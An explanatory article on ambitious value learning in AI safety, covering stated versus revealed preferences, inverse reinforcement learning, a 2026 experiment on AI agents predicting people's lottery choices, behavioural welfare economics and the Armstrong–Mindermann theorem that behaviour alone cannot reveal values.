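# Ambitious Value Learning: Inferring What a Person Actually Values

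## What ambitious value learning is

Ambitious value learning is a proposal in AI safety for giving a very capable AI system the right aim. The system would take in data about a person, infer what the person cares about, and express it as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. It would then act to make that number as high as it can. The proposal is ambitious because the utility function must still lead to good outcomes when a system much more capable than any human pursues it, including in situations no human has ever faced.

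Most of the difficulty comes from the data. People misreport what they want and make choices they themselves call mistakes. A system that follows their words or choices exactly will repeat these errors.

### Words, choices and values

A dieter says "no cake" in the morning, eats cake at a party in the evening and regrets it at bedtime. The dieter's stated preferences, or what they say they want, are against cake. Their revealed preferences, or what their choices imply they want if we assume they choose well, are for it. Their actual values are what they care about setting aside error, ignorance and misreporting, and it is not obvious which of the day's events shows them. The regret seems to support the morning statement, but the cake is gone by bedtime, so regretting it then requires no sacrifice.

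Economists have usually inferred preferences from choices rather than from what people say, because people can say anything without consequence. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives reasons to doubt this approach. At four companies that switched their retirement plans from opt-in to automatic enrolment, the share of employees who had joined within six months of hire rose from between 25% and 43% to between 86% and 96%. It is hard to believe that the new default changed how much these employees valued a pension. Self-reports are unreliable too. At another company, many workers said they would soon save more, and almost none did. Beshears and colleagues would still give self-reports some weight, since it would be odd to ignore a person's own view of what they want.

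Sometimes people choose against their values only because they are misinformed. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, imagined a pneumonia patient who asks for medicine B in the false belief that it works better than medicine A. Correcting the belief changes the preference. Harsanyi called the request for B an "actual preference", which is nearly the opposite of "actual values" as used here. The dieter is a harder case because the dieter has no false belief to correct.

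A field experiment in Amsterdam comes close to the dieter's situation. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees a free snack to be delivered in a week, and asked them to choose from fruit, chocolate bars and salty snacks. A week later, everyone could choose again. Between 62% and 82% of those who had picked fruit now took an unhealthy snack, depending on how hungry they were on the two occasions. At most 8% of those who had picked an unhealthy snack moved to fruit. People who were equally hungry both times also switched from fruit to unhealthy snacks, so failing to foresee their own hunger does not explain the result.

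Both of these were choices, so both count under revealed preference theory, even though they conflict. Read and van Leeuwen used a made-up example to show how one consistent rule can produce both choices. Suppose fruit brings 25 units of benefit when eaten and 200 later, chocolate brings 100 when eaten and 100 later, and people give half weight to anything that doesn't happen right now.

| When the person chooses | Fruit | Chocolate |
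|---|---|---|
| On the spot | 25 + ½ × 200 = 125 | 100 + ½ × 100 = 150 |
| In advance | ½ × (25 + 200) = 112.5 | ½ × (100 + 100) = 100 |

The person chooses fruit when deciding in advance but chocolate when deciding on the spot. An observer could know the exact rule behind these choices and still not know which to serve. If the half weight is a flaw in the person's reasoning, the person values fruit more. If it reflects how much the person cares about the present, choosing chocolate at the moment of eating is not a mistake. To decide between these interpretations, the observer needs a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as a value or a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply it. Beshears and colleagues came to the same conclusion about present-biased choices in general.

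### Shah's definition

Later work usually starts from the definition in Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018). Shah, an AI safety researcher, described the idea as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. The function should capture what humans care about, so that a system better than humans at pursuing it can make the world better for them than they could have made it themselves. In the discussion under the essay, Shah said he would argue against ambitious value learning because it is hard to achieve and probably the wrong goal. The essay is part of the sequence *Value Learning*, which collects arguments about whether the approach is feasible.

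Shah presented ambitious value learning as an answer only to the specification problem, which is the problem of defining the behaviour one wants from an AI system, as opposed to getting a real system to produce it. A definition can count as an answer even if it is hopelessly impractical, so Shah allowed unlimited computing power and unlimited data. The data could come from placing a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and watching what they do. These assumptions set aside several engineering problems that anyone building such a system would still face: the system might act on its utility function before it has finished learning it, the function might fail in conditions unlike the training data, and the learning process might get stuck on a poor answer.

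One reader objected that the false memories spoil the data, because a person given a different past may become a different person with different values. Shah suggested adding simulated experiences on top of the person's real memories, with the present person as the starting point. He also conceded that if different experiences really do lead to different values, then any scheme that has an AI system maximise the "true" human utility function is in trouble, whether or not it learns the function from behaviour.

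Whether a single true utility function exists is disputed, because people contradict themselves and no one utility function fits contradictory choices. Shah replied that one could in principle rank every possible course of action from worst to best, then call any function that favours the top one the right function. Another reader pointed out that this depends entirely on "best", which nobody has said how to measure. Shah agreed that he was using the word normatively. His reply defends the existence of a right function, but only for someone who already accepts that there is a best way to make all the hard judgment calls.

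### Ambitious and narrow

Most systems that learn what people want attempt only narrow value learning, which Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* (2019) defines as producing the behaviour that people want within some limited domain, with no expectation that it carries over to new circumstances. The simplest kind is imitation, which can do no better than the person it copies. A system that learns from people's judgments of its behaviour can outperform them, because people can often recognise a good performance that they could not give. Shah treated the scope of the domain as a matter of degree, with learning which food someone likes near the narrow end and learning their life goals near the broad end.

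Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had distinguished ambitious from narrow value learning by the kind of goal learned. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital, he described an ambitious learner as one that learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to go on pursuing them after the person's death. A narrow learner learns the subgoals the person is working on, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without adding new ones. Christiano's definition of narrow value learning does not quite match Shah's. Shah counts pure imitation as narrow value learning, but a reader of Shah's essay thought that Christiano's definition excludes it, because an imitator need not learn any goals.

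Christiano thought that safety researchers had dismissed the narrow approach too quickly. Some of people's instrumental goals are fairly clear, such as keeping control of the AI systems they use or learning more about what they want, and a capable system could use all its ingenuity to pursue them without first working out what the person ultimately values. But he also recognised that a sufficiently clever machine will make long-term plans that no human would have thought of, and that correcting a person's recognisable mistakes gives little guidance about which of those plans to prefer.

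### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The main technical tool for both projects is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each state of the world. The learner uses trial and error to find a policy, a full description of what to do in every situation, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. This is narrow value learning on a very large scale, since nobody would use those route preferences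 to decide, for example, where a city should put its hospitals.

No one behaves perfectly consistently, so the method needs some allowance for error. The usual one is to treat people as "noisily rational", or Boltzmann-rational: they choose better options more often, but not always. In symbols,

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′)),

where P(a | s) is the chance that the person takes action a in state s, Q(s, a) is the value of that action (its immediate reward plus the rewards that should follow from it), and the sum runs over every action a′ open to the person. The number β measures how reliably the person picks what is better.

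If a person chooses between fruit, worth 3, and cake, worth 2, and β is 1, then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) is about 7.4, so the person takes fruit with probability 20.1 / 27.5, or 73%. With β = 3 the probability is 95%, and with β = 0 it is 50%.

An observer uses the same formula backwards, to infer values from choices. Suppose the dieter eats cake on eight evenings out of ten and fruit on the other two. The odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so at β = 1 cake must be worth 1.39 more than fruit. At β = 0.5 the gap doubles to 2.77. But cake is worth more at every positive β, because a noisily rational person is always more likely to choose the better option. The formula can therefore describe a dieter who values fruit more and occasionally slips, but not one who slips most evenings.

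The assumption is nonetheless standard. It underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models on people's comparisons between answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) objects that a fixed β treats every departure from a person's real preferences as random noise, when many lean in one direction. For example, when told about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, most people judge it likelier that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, though the first can't be likelier than the second. More answers like that would make the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also argues that a person would have to know the value of every action perfectly to err in exactly the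 Boltzmann pattern.

The formula can be used without assuming that people make mistakes. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, the same equation describes people who always choose what is best for them, and whose behaviour looks random only because the observer cannot see all their reasons. On the two evenings when the dieter chose fruit, for example, the cake may have been stale. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, so the observer could not learn from any number of such choices whether the dieter ever made a mistake.

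### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano devised a thought experiment, the easy goal inference problem, to test whether better data and better models would resolve this. It assumes a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and a computer with no limits. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". The problem is easy in that all the ordinary obstacles are gone, but Christiano thought it remained wide open. Shah treats it as the same problem as ambitious value learning with infinite data and computing power.

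The reason is that a perfect model of behaviour leads only to imitation. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Machine learning improves a model of a person by making its predictions more accurate. The complete table is the end of that road, since nothing can predict the person better.
2. A system that acts on the table does what the person would do. It serves the dieter cake on eight evenings out of ten, and if it plans a city it repeats the human planner's oversights.
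3. To do better than the person, the system must depart from the table in some places and stick to it in others.
4. Every entry in the table is a correct prediction. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to depart from one entry and keep another.

The system lacks a mistake model, an account of how a person's behaviour departs from what would serve their values. Christiano called this model "the main affair". It determines which behaviour to discard and which to keep as evidence of what the person wants.

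Fitting a reward function instead of a table does not avoid the problem. Rawat and Rust describe a trivial reward function that always fits, in which each action's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For the dieter, that gives −0.22 for cake and −1.61 for fruit. With β = 1, the noisy-choice formula turns those rewards back into the observed 80% and 20%. The reward function only restates the dieter's habits, and a system that maximised it in this one choice would serve cake every evening.

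A different mistake model leads to a different conclusion from the same table. If the dieter's errors are random, the dieter values cake. If the dieter gives too much weight to the present, the dieter may well value fruit, and a helpful system would keep cake out of the house. Christiano allowed that a simple error model is good enough in narrow domains where people act more or less rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubted it would be good enough for running a company or setting policy. Human decisions come from a messy set of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and he expected that fully describing their errors would be no easier than fully describing human behaviour. It was also suspected that a learner could not infer the mistake model from more of the same data, and an impossibility proof later confirmed this for behaviour alone. Errors in the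 learned values matter more as the system becomes more capable, because optimising hard for a slightly wrong utility function can do great damage, an instance of Goodhart's law.

Proposals that never mention mistakes tend to contain a mistake model anyway. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, one reader suggested first learning how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, then learning their values only from lives that went that way. Shah read this as assuming that people may be wrong in anything they do except when they talk about how they want their life to go. Under that assumption, the system would trust the dieter's morning announcement. Shah thought the assumption was better than most of its kind but possibly still false. For example, people say they want freedom from manipulation, but they might be better off if they let an AI system argue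 with them about what they care about. The reader replied that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go, too.

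## Stated and chosen preferences compared: a 2026 experiment

An AI agent that acts for someone can learn what they want from their words or from their choices. Words can be more exact than a handful of choices, but people leave things out. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and ends up with a non-refundable ticket and an extremely long layover. The two economists ran an experiment using choices between lotteries, which are gambles with known prizes and odds, to find out whether an agent learns more from words or from choices.

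### The experiment

The participants were adults in the United States, recruited online between February and April 2026. Each picked one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and had to spend at least 60 seconds on the instructions. Ellis and Huang gave the 13 choices to one agent and the written instructions to another, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each agent predicted what the participant would choose from 13 new but similar pairs. The participants then made those choices themselves, without knowing that their answers would be used to score the agents. A random draw decided which lottery paid out as a bonus, and it could be one that an agent had picked, so participants had a reason to write useful instructions.

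Ellis and Huang analysed 267 of the 296 people who finished. They dropped six whose instructions were uninformative (one had written only "select A") and 23 who had pasted text into the box, because they wanted instructions written by humans.

| What the predictor had to go on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
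| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, using a standard economic model instead of Claude | 75% |

Agents guessed better from a person's choices than from their written instructions, by a small but statistically clear three percentage points. Compared with guessing about a stranger (first row), choices added nine points and written instructions added six. Two choices from the harder pairs were enough to match the written instructions. In the easy pairs, one option was plainly better, so a person's answers revealed little about that person. Claude did no better than the economic model in the last row, which combines a simple utility function for money with the noisy-choice formula described earlier.

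Ellis and Huang think the participants' own descriptions predicted less well because people have trouble putting their preferences into words. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters against the participants' 239, and used "expected" and "value" far more often, where people wrote "highest" and "chance". But Claude wrote its descriptions by summarising the 13 choices, so it is not surprising that they predicted about as well as the choices did. The result shows that text can carry the information, but not that the participants tried to convey the same information and failed. Some of them may have described how they wanted to choose and then chosen differently.

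Results also varied a lot between participants. Choices worked better for 46% of them, words worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the remaining 27% (the figures are rounded). With only 13 questions, one answer moves a person's score by almost eight percentage points, so some of this split must be luck.

Before making the new choices, each participant decided which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that turned out to be better, which is not significantly different from chance. Most people (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that their expectations were inaccurate. On average, those who chose the agent with their instructions expected it to do better than the other, but it did worse. Luck is again part of the explanation, since nobody can foresee which agent will get one more question right.

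The main results held up when Ellis and Huang replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with two differences. GPT wrote worse descriptions than Claude, and an agent using them scored 71%, no better than with people's own instructions. The models also differed when they were given both a person's words and choices and the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the words 67% of the time and GPT 49%. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain this, though they did not test it. Two agents with the same evidence about the same person would sometimes act differently because they use different models.

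### A reversal in numbers

All these scores measure how well an agent predicts a person's later choices. A person's persistent bias will show up in both rounds, and an agent that copies it will be marked right. If someone writes "go for the highest average payment" and then can't resist a sure thing, the agent that followed the instructions is marked wrong, even if the person would stand by them on reflection. Ellis and Huang acknowledge in their conclusion that a person's true preferences may be unclear when words and choices diverge.

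Some of the experiment's questions raise this problem. Six of the 13 pairs in each round tested for the kind of reversal that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. One group of questions used the odds below, but the prizes are only for illustration.

- A: $30 for certain. B: an 80% chance of $40, otherwise nothing.
- C: a 25% chance of $30. D: a 20% chance of $40.

Many people prefer A to B but D to C. This is called the common-ratio effect because C and D are A and B with the chance of winning cut to a quarter.

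According to expected utility theory, a person attaches a utility to each prize and picks the lottery with the highest average utility, weighting each prize by its probability. Let u($30) and u($40) be the utilities of the prizes, and set the utility of winning nothing to zero, which makes no difference to the ranking. Then:

1. Choosing A over B means that u($30) > 0.8 × u($40).
2. Choosing D over C means that 0.2 × u($40) > 0.25 × u($30).
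3. Multiplying both sides of the second line by four gives 0.8 × u($40) > u($30), which contradicts the first.

No utility function for money fits both choices, so a learner that assumes one has to treat at least one choice as a mistake. Choosing A could be a mistake if certainty attracts the person more than it should. Choosing D could be a mistake if 20% and 25% look so alike that the person only compared the prizes. Or perhaps neither is a mistake, because going home with nothing feels worse after turning down a sure $30 than after losing a long shot, and the person cares about that feeling. In that case, the learner's description of the outcomes is missing that feeling.

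Chance could also produce the pattern. Suppose a noisily rational person values A more than B and picks it 80% of the time. Cutting the odds to a quarter also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter, so by the noisy-choice formula the same person picks C over D only 59% of the time. About one time in three (0.80 × 0.41), they will pick A and then D, and the choice of D will be a mistake.

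Three quarters of the participants showed at least one reversal in the first round. Each additional reversal was associated with a drop of 4.1 points in accuracy for the agent given the person's instructions, but only 2.6 points for the agent given their choices. Among people with no reversals, the two agents did about equally well. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who reverse more have more complicated preferences, which are hard to describe but are revealed by their choices. However, the numbers would look the same if the reversals were errors that people leave out of their instructions because they don't endorse them. In that case, the agent given the choices did better because it reproduced people's mistakes more accurately.

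Leonard Savage, whose axioms are a standard basis for expected utility theory, did call a reversal of his own a mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) retell the story in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with an 89% chance of $500,000, a 10% chance of $2.5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. His axioms ruled out holding both preferences, so he imagined all four gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets. In each pair, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took. The other 11 offered a choice between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the certain money, changed his second answer to match, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but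 point out that Savage had only found a third situation in which he trusted his inclinations more. Someone else could start from a different situation and correct the other answer.

### Purifying preferences

Welfare economists have faced this problem for longer than AI researchers. They traditionally judged policies by whether people got what they would choose, but that standard breaks down when a person's choices conflict. Behavioural welfare economists often treat the conflicts as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, for example, count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

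Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a version that is almost a value-learning algorithm. They imagined a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor fits the answers with cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people treat some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. The doctor then replaces the distorted probabilities with the true ones and chooses a treatment using the fitted utility function.

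In the lotteries above, suppose a person treats an 80% chance as if it were 60%, 25% as 30% and 20% as 26%, and values $40 at 1.3 times as much as $30. If $30 is worth 1, B feels worth 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78, less than A at 1. D feels worth 0.26 × 1.3 = 0.34, more than C at 0.30. So the person picks A and D. With the true probabilities, B is worth 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 and beats A. The doctor would overrule the choice of A and keep the choice of D.

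Infante and colleagues question whether people made an error at all. The survey told them the probabilities, so someone who had just read about a 1% chance would presumably answer "1%" if asked how likely it was. They chose as if they had false beliefs about the probabilities, without actually having them. The method counts these choices as errors only because it assumes that expected utility theory is the right way to reason.

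Their wider criticism is that purification presupposes an "inner rational agent", with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They illustrate it with Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. The display could still influence him, because knowing how good fruit is for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake may not settle which matters more. If it doesn't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is displayed more prominently, and Joe has no hidden preference to recover.

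Infante and colleagues still accept that some choices are mistakes. Someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made one, since everyone would rather pay less. They also don't object to a doctor adjusting a patient's answers to fit a model, which they call regularisation, as long as nobody treats the result as a discovery about the patient. Regularisation may be good enough for choosing between two treatments. It is less suitable for ambitious value learning, because a system that maximised the resulting utility function would pursue the modeller's arbitrary choices as hard as the patient's values.

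Defenders of purification have responded in different ways. *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), a reply by Infante and colleagues to a comment by Hausman, acknowledges that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification needs no inner agent if its standard is structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but consistency only rules out keeping both A and D, and a learner needs to know which one to drop.

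### Letting choices define welfare

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) tried to do without hidden preferences. By their criterion, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They set aside "ancillary conditions", features such as timing or the order of a list that may affect a choice but that an adviser doesn't count as part of the options. If a person picks fruit over chocolate in advance and chocolate over fruit on the spot, the criterion ranks neither above the other.

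The criterion never ranks options in a cycle, even when a person's choices are inconsistent. Suppose it ranked fruit above cake, cake above crisps and crisps above fruit. Then someone offered all three could not choose any of them, because a higher-ranked option would always be available. People do choose something, so the cycle can't arise. Bernheim and Rangel also proved that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes contradicting a person's choice.

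Bernheim and Rangel's approach finds no mistake in the choices between the four lotteries. It treats each lottery as an option in its own right, so A is better than B and D is better than C. But this leaves a system with no utility function to apply to lotteries the person has never seen, and the system can never improve on a choice it counts as evidence. Improving on the person was the whole difficulty in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, and here it is possible only if someone first excludes some of the person's choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this but recognise that choices alone cannot determine which to exclude, so their approach needs a normative assumption too.

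Bernheim later proposed excluding choices that rest on a misunderstanding. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she remembers it holding bananas, but it holds pears, and she would rather have the apples in the red box. She chose the wrong box even though nothing was wrong with her taste in fruit, and Bernheim argues that economics has produced no evidence against people's judgments about what they like. He agrees with the critics that "true preferences" are fictions. He thinks people weigh the different aspects of their experience only when they have to choose, and may weigh them differently each time. If someone would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is put, he concludes only that it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to them.

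Robert Sugden had extended the inner-agent criticism to this framework in a 2018 book, and Bernheim (2021) answered him in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden conceded that accepting ambiguity requires no inner agent, but maintained that excluding choices can reintroduce the assumption of one. His example is a study that Bernheim co-wrote, in which people valued the same investment described as a final sum and as a rate of return. If someone who didn't understand compound interest gave two different values, the researchers treated the one based on the final sum as correct. Sugden objected that a rate of return describes the investment just as well, and that an ordinary person may never work out the final sum. Whether he is right depends on whether the person held a false belief, as Harsanyi's patient did. Someone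 who expected 7% a year to turn $100 into $170 after ten years, when the answer is $197, held one, but someone who just thought that 7% sounded decent did not.

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021), the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands Sugden's criticism. She treats a person's latent preferences as those they would reach through ideal, well-informed reasoning from their current interests. Sugden replied that a person's sense of what matters may depend on context as much as their choice of snack does. If so, ideal reasoning would start from different interests on different days.

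### From behaviour to mental states

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, find the same difficulty in most machine learning that uses data about people. Developers want to know a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion, but they train the system to predict behaviour. The paper's main example is a "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and restocks it. The owner can't resist Doritos and has kept the habit in check by buying only small bags. The pantry orders larger and larger bags, and the owner eats them, as predicted. More data would improve the predictions without revealing what the owner wants. Kleinberg et al. compare the task to sonar, where a submarine crew needs the physics of sound in water to turn echo times into distances. Similarly, a system that learns from behaviour would need psychology to infer mental states.

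An audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found that, in the United States, the algorithm that orders users' feeds ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after accounting for how much the content interested the user. In India, it ranked posts by friends of another religion lower. When asked, users said they valued both groups' posts equally, though they may have given the answer that made them look good. But the algorithm that suggests new friends showed no such pattern, and people choose friends more deliberately than they click on posts. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure also seemed to increase the bias. These results are fair evidence that the feed algorithm had learned from clicks its users would not endorse.

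Kleinberg et al. suggest comparing behaviours that involve different amounts of thought, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end. Where the two diverge, the clicks are probably misleading. But even the most careful behaviour in the data may be somewhat biased, and estimating what a fully deliberate person would do requires a mathematical model of how bias changes with deliberation. Developers could also survey a small number of users and apply the answers to similar people. Where doubt remains, the pantry could keep ordering vegetables and limit its orders of Doritos.

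All of this assumes that people's more deliberate choices are the ones to trust. Kleinberg et al. define preferences that way in a note, and add that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean". The assumption works well for Doritos, since the owner had already decided to limit them. It works less well for the lotteries. Ellis and Huang showed participants each lottery's average payment and variability before they chose, and three quarters of the participants still reversed their preference at least once.

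## A proof that behaviour alone does not reveal values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner cannot work out both a person's biases and their values from behaviour without further assumptions. Even if the learner knew how the person would behave in every situation, every possible reward function would still fit that behaviour. More data alone would therefore not settle the disputes about snacks, lotteries and retirement plans, which each concern a handful of choices. When many theories fit the data, scientists rely on Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that here it favours the wrong answers.

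### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function R holds everything the person cares about, on a scale from −1 to 1. The planner p turns that reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. If π is the person's policy, then

p(R) = π.

A perfectly rational planner turns R into the policy that collects the most reward, while a forgetful or impulsive planner turns the same R into a policy that collects less. To recover R from π alone, the observer needs some idea of p. Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer the best possible chance by assuming it fully knows both π, as in Christiano's complete table, and how the environment responds to actions.

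A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy π if the planner returns π when given that reward function. The first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. To prove it, take any R and let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π.

Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are less serious. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which policy is best. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has watched a rational person in enough different environments, but this may not help with an irrational person, who can be irrational in all of them.

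### One choice, four explanations

Suppose a person picks chocolate over an apple, although they value the apple at 1 and the chocolate at 0. An AI system observes the choice, selects an explanation for it, and serves whichever snack the reward function in that explanation ranks higher. The system's regret is the value of the better snack minus the value of the one it serves, both measured by the person's actual values. Here are four explanations that fit the choice.

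| Planner | Reward for apple | Reward for chocolate | System serves | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive: adds 1.5 to chocolate, then takes the higher | 1 | 0 | Apple | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the higher | 0 | 1 | Chocolate | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lower | 0 | −1 | Apple | 0 |
| Indifferent: takes chocolate whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Either (coin toss) | 0.5 on average |

In this story, the impulsive explanation is true. The anti-greedy explanation also leads the system to serve the apple, but only because this person happened to choose against their values. If they had valued the chocolate, the anti-greedy explanation would have led the system to serve the wrong snack.

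A fifth explanation negates both halves of the true one. The person values the apple at −1 and the chocolate at 0, and their planner flips the sign of every reward before acting impulsively on the result. After the flip, the apple counts for 1 and the chocolate for 0, but impulse adds 1.5 to the chocolate, so the person takes it. A system that accepted this explanation would serve chocolate, with a regret of 1.

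Moving the chocolate to a cupboard and watching again doesn't settle the matter. If the person now takes the apple, the impulse may have weakened, or they may enjoy chocolate only when it is in front of them. A reward function can give different values to chocolate on the table and chocolate in the cupboard, so it can fit both choices without either being a mistake.

### The cost of guessing wrong

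A system that knows nothing about R can't find a cautious policy that does fairly well whatever R turns out to be. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using a bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). That paper studies robots whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. If any kind of error is possible, the robot can't tell whether it should stand in the shower or bake cakes.

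Write Reg(π, R) for the regret of policy π under reward function R, which is the most reward any policy could collect minus what π collects. (Here π is the system's own policy, not the person's.) The bound is

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

The right-hand side is half of the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function. The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite:

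1. Choose the R with the largest gap between the best and the worst policy. If the best collects M and the worst collects m, the worst possible regret is M − m.
2. Suppose the system's policy collects V under R. Its regret is M − V.
3. Under −R every total changes sign. The best possible total is now −m and the system collects −V, so its regret is V − m.
4. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

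The first theorem implies that the person's behaviour can't show whether R or −R is correct. In the snack example, chocolate is worth 0 and the apple is worth either 1 or −1. Serving the apple loses 1 if it is worth −1, and serving chocolate loses 1 if the apple is worth 1. Tossing a coin loses 0.5 on average in both cases, and no other way of choosing guarantees a smaller average loss. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar example with two states, either of which might be the valuable one. Alternating between them loses half the attainable value in either case, and no other policy has a better worst case.

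The bound describes the worst case, so a system will not necessarily lose half of what it could have achieved. It loses nothing if it happens to guess correctly, but can lose everything if it is confident in a wrong guess. Everitt and colleagues did not find the result surprising, because if every kind of error is allowed, the observed reward need not be related to the true one. They took it as a reason to state assumptions openly, for example that designers have made sure the reward signal is correct in certain states, such as when the robot is back in the laboratory. For human values, the equivalent assumption would be that people choose well in certain situations.

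### Why simplicity does not help

Computer scientists call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems. They show that no learner can do well without assumptions, but they rarely matter in practice, because a preference for simple hypotheses is usually enough. Here, that preference would not eliminate a planner that ignores its own reward function, which is among the simplest explanations available even though it looks contrived.

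Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. They then build three "degenerate" pairs directly from the person's policy π:

- An indifferent planner with zero reward. The planner returns π whatever it receives, and the reward is 0 everywhere. The person wants nothing and acts from pure habit.
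- A greedy planner with a reward for whatever the person does. The action that π selects in each state earns 1 and every other action earns 0. The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so the person never makes a mistake.
- An anti-greedy planner with that reward negated. The action that π selects earns −1, every other action earns 0, and the planner takes the lowest. The person always does what they like least.

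No compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π, because running the planner on the reward function produces π. A short wrapper is also enough to turn a program for π into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, the wrapper is a planner that ignores its input and returns π, plus a reward function that always gives 0. For the greedy pair, it is a reward function that checks whether an action matches π, plus a loop that picks the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair uses the greedy pair's wrapper with two minus signs added.

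The wrapper is equally short whether π belongs to a thermostat or a person. If the shortest program for someone's behaviour were a billion bits long and the wrapper were 200, the degenerate pair would be about a billion and 200 bits long. So running the simplest compatible pair to get π, then adding the wrapper, produces a degenerate pair only slightly longer than the simplest. This is proved for any programming language in which the wrapping steps are short.

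The proof also covers the negation of any planner-reward pair, including the pair that people would consider correct. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of the reward function it receives and then proceeds as p would. Given −R, it flips the sign back and returns p(R), which is π. The negated pair therefore predicts the same behaviour and needs only two extra minus signs. But if (p, R) is the correct pair, a system that maximised −R would pursue whatever the person most wants to avoid.

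Even a slight difference in length could let a learner tell the correct pair from its negation. A learner that uses Occam's razor usually halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. If the minus signs added ten bits, the learner would strongly favour the correct pair. But which of the two is longer depends on details of the programming language. A search for the smallest number takes no more code than a search for the largest, so a planner and its negation could easily have the same length.

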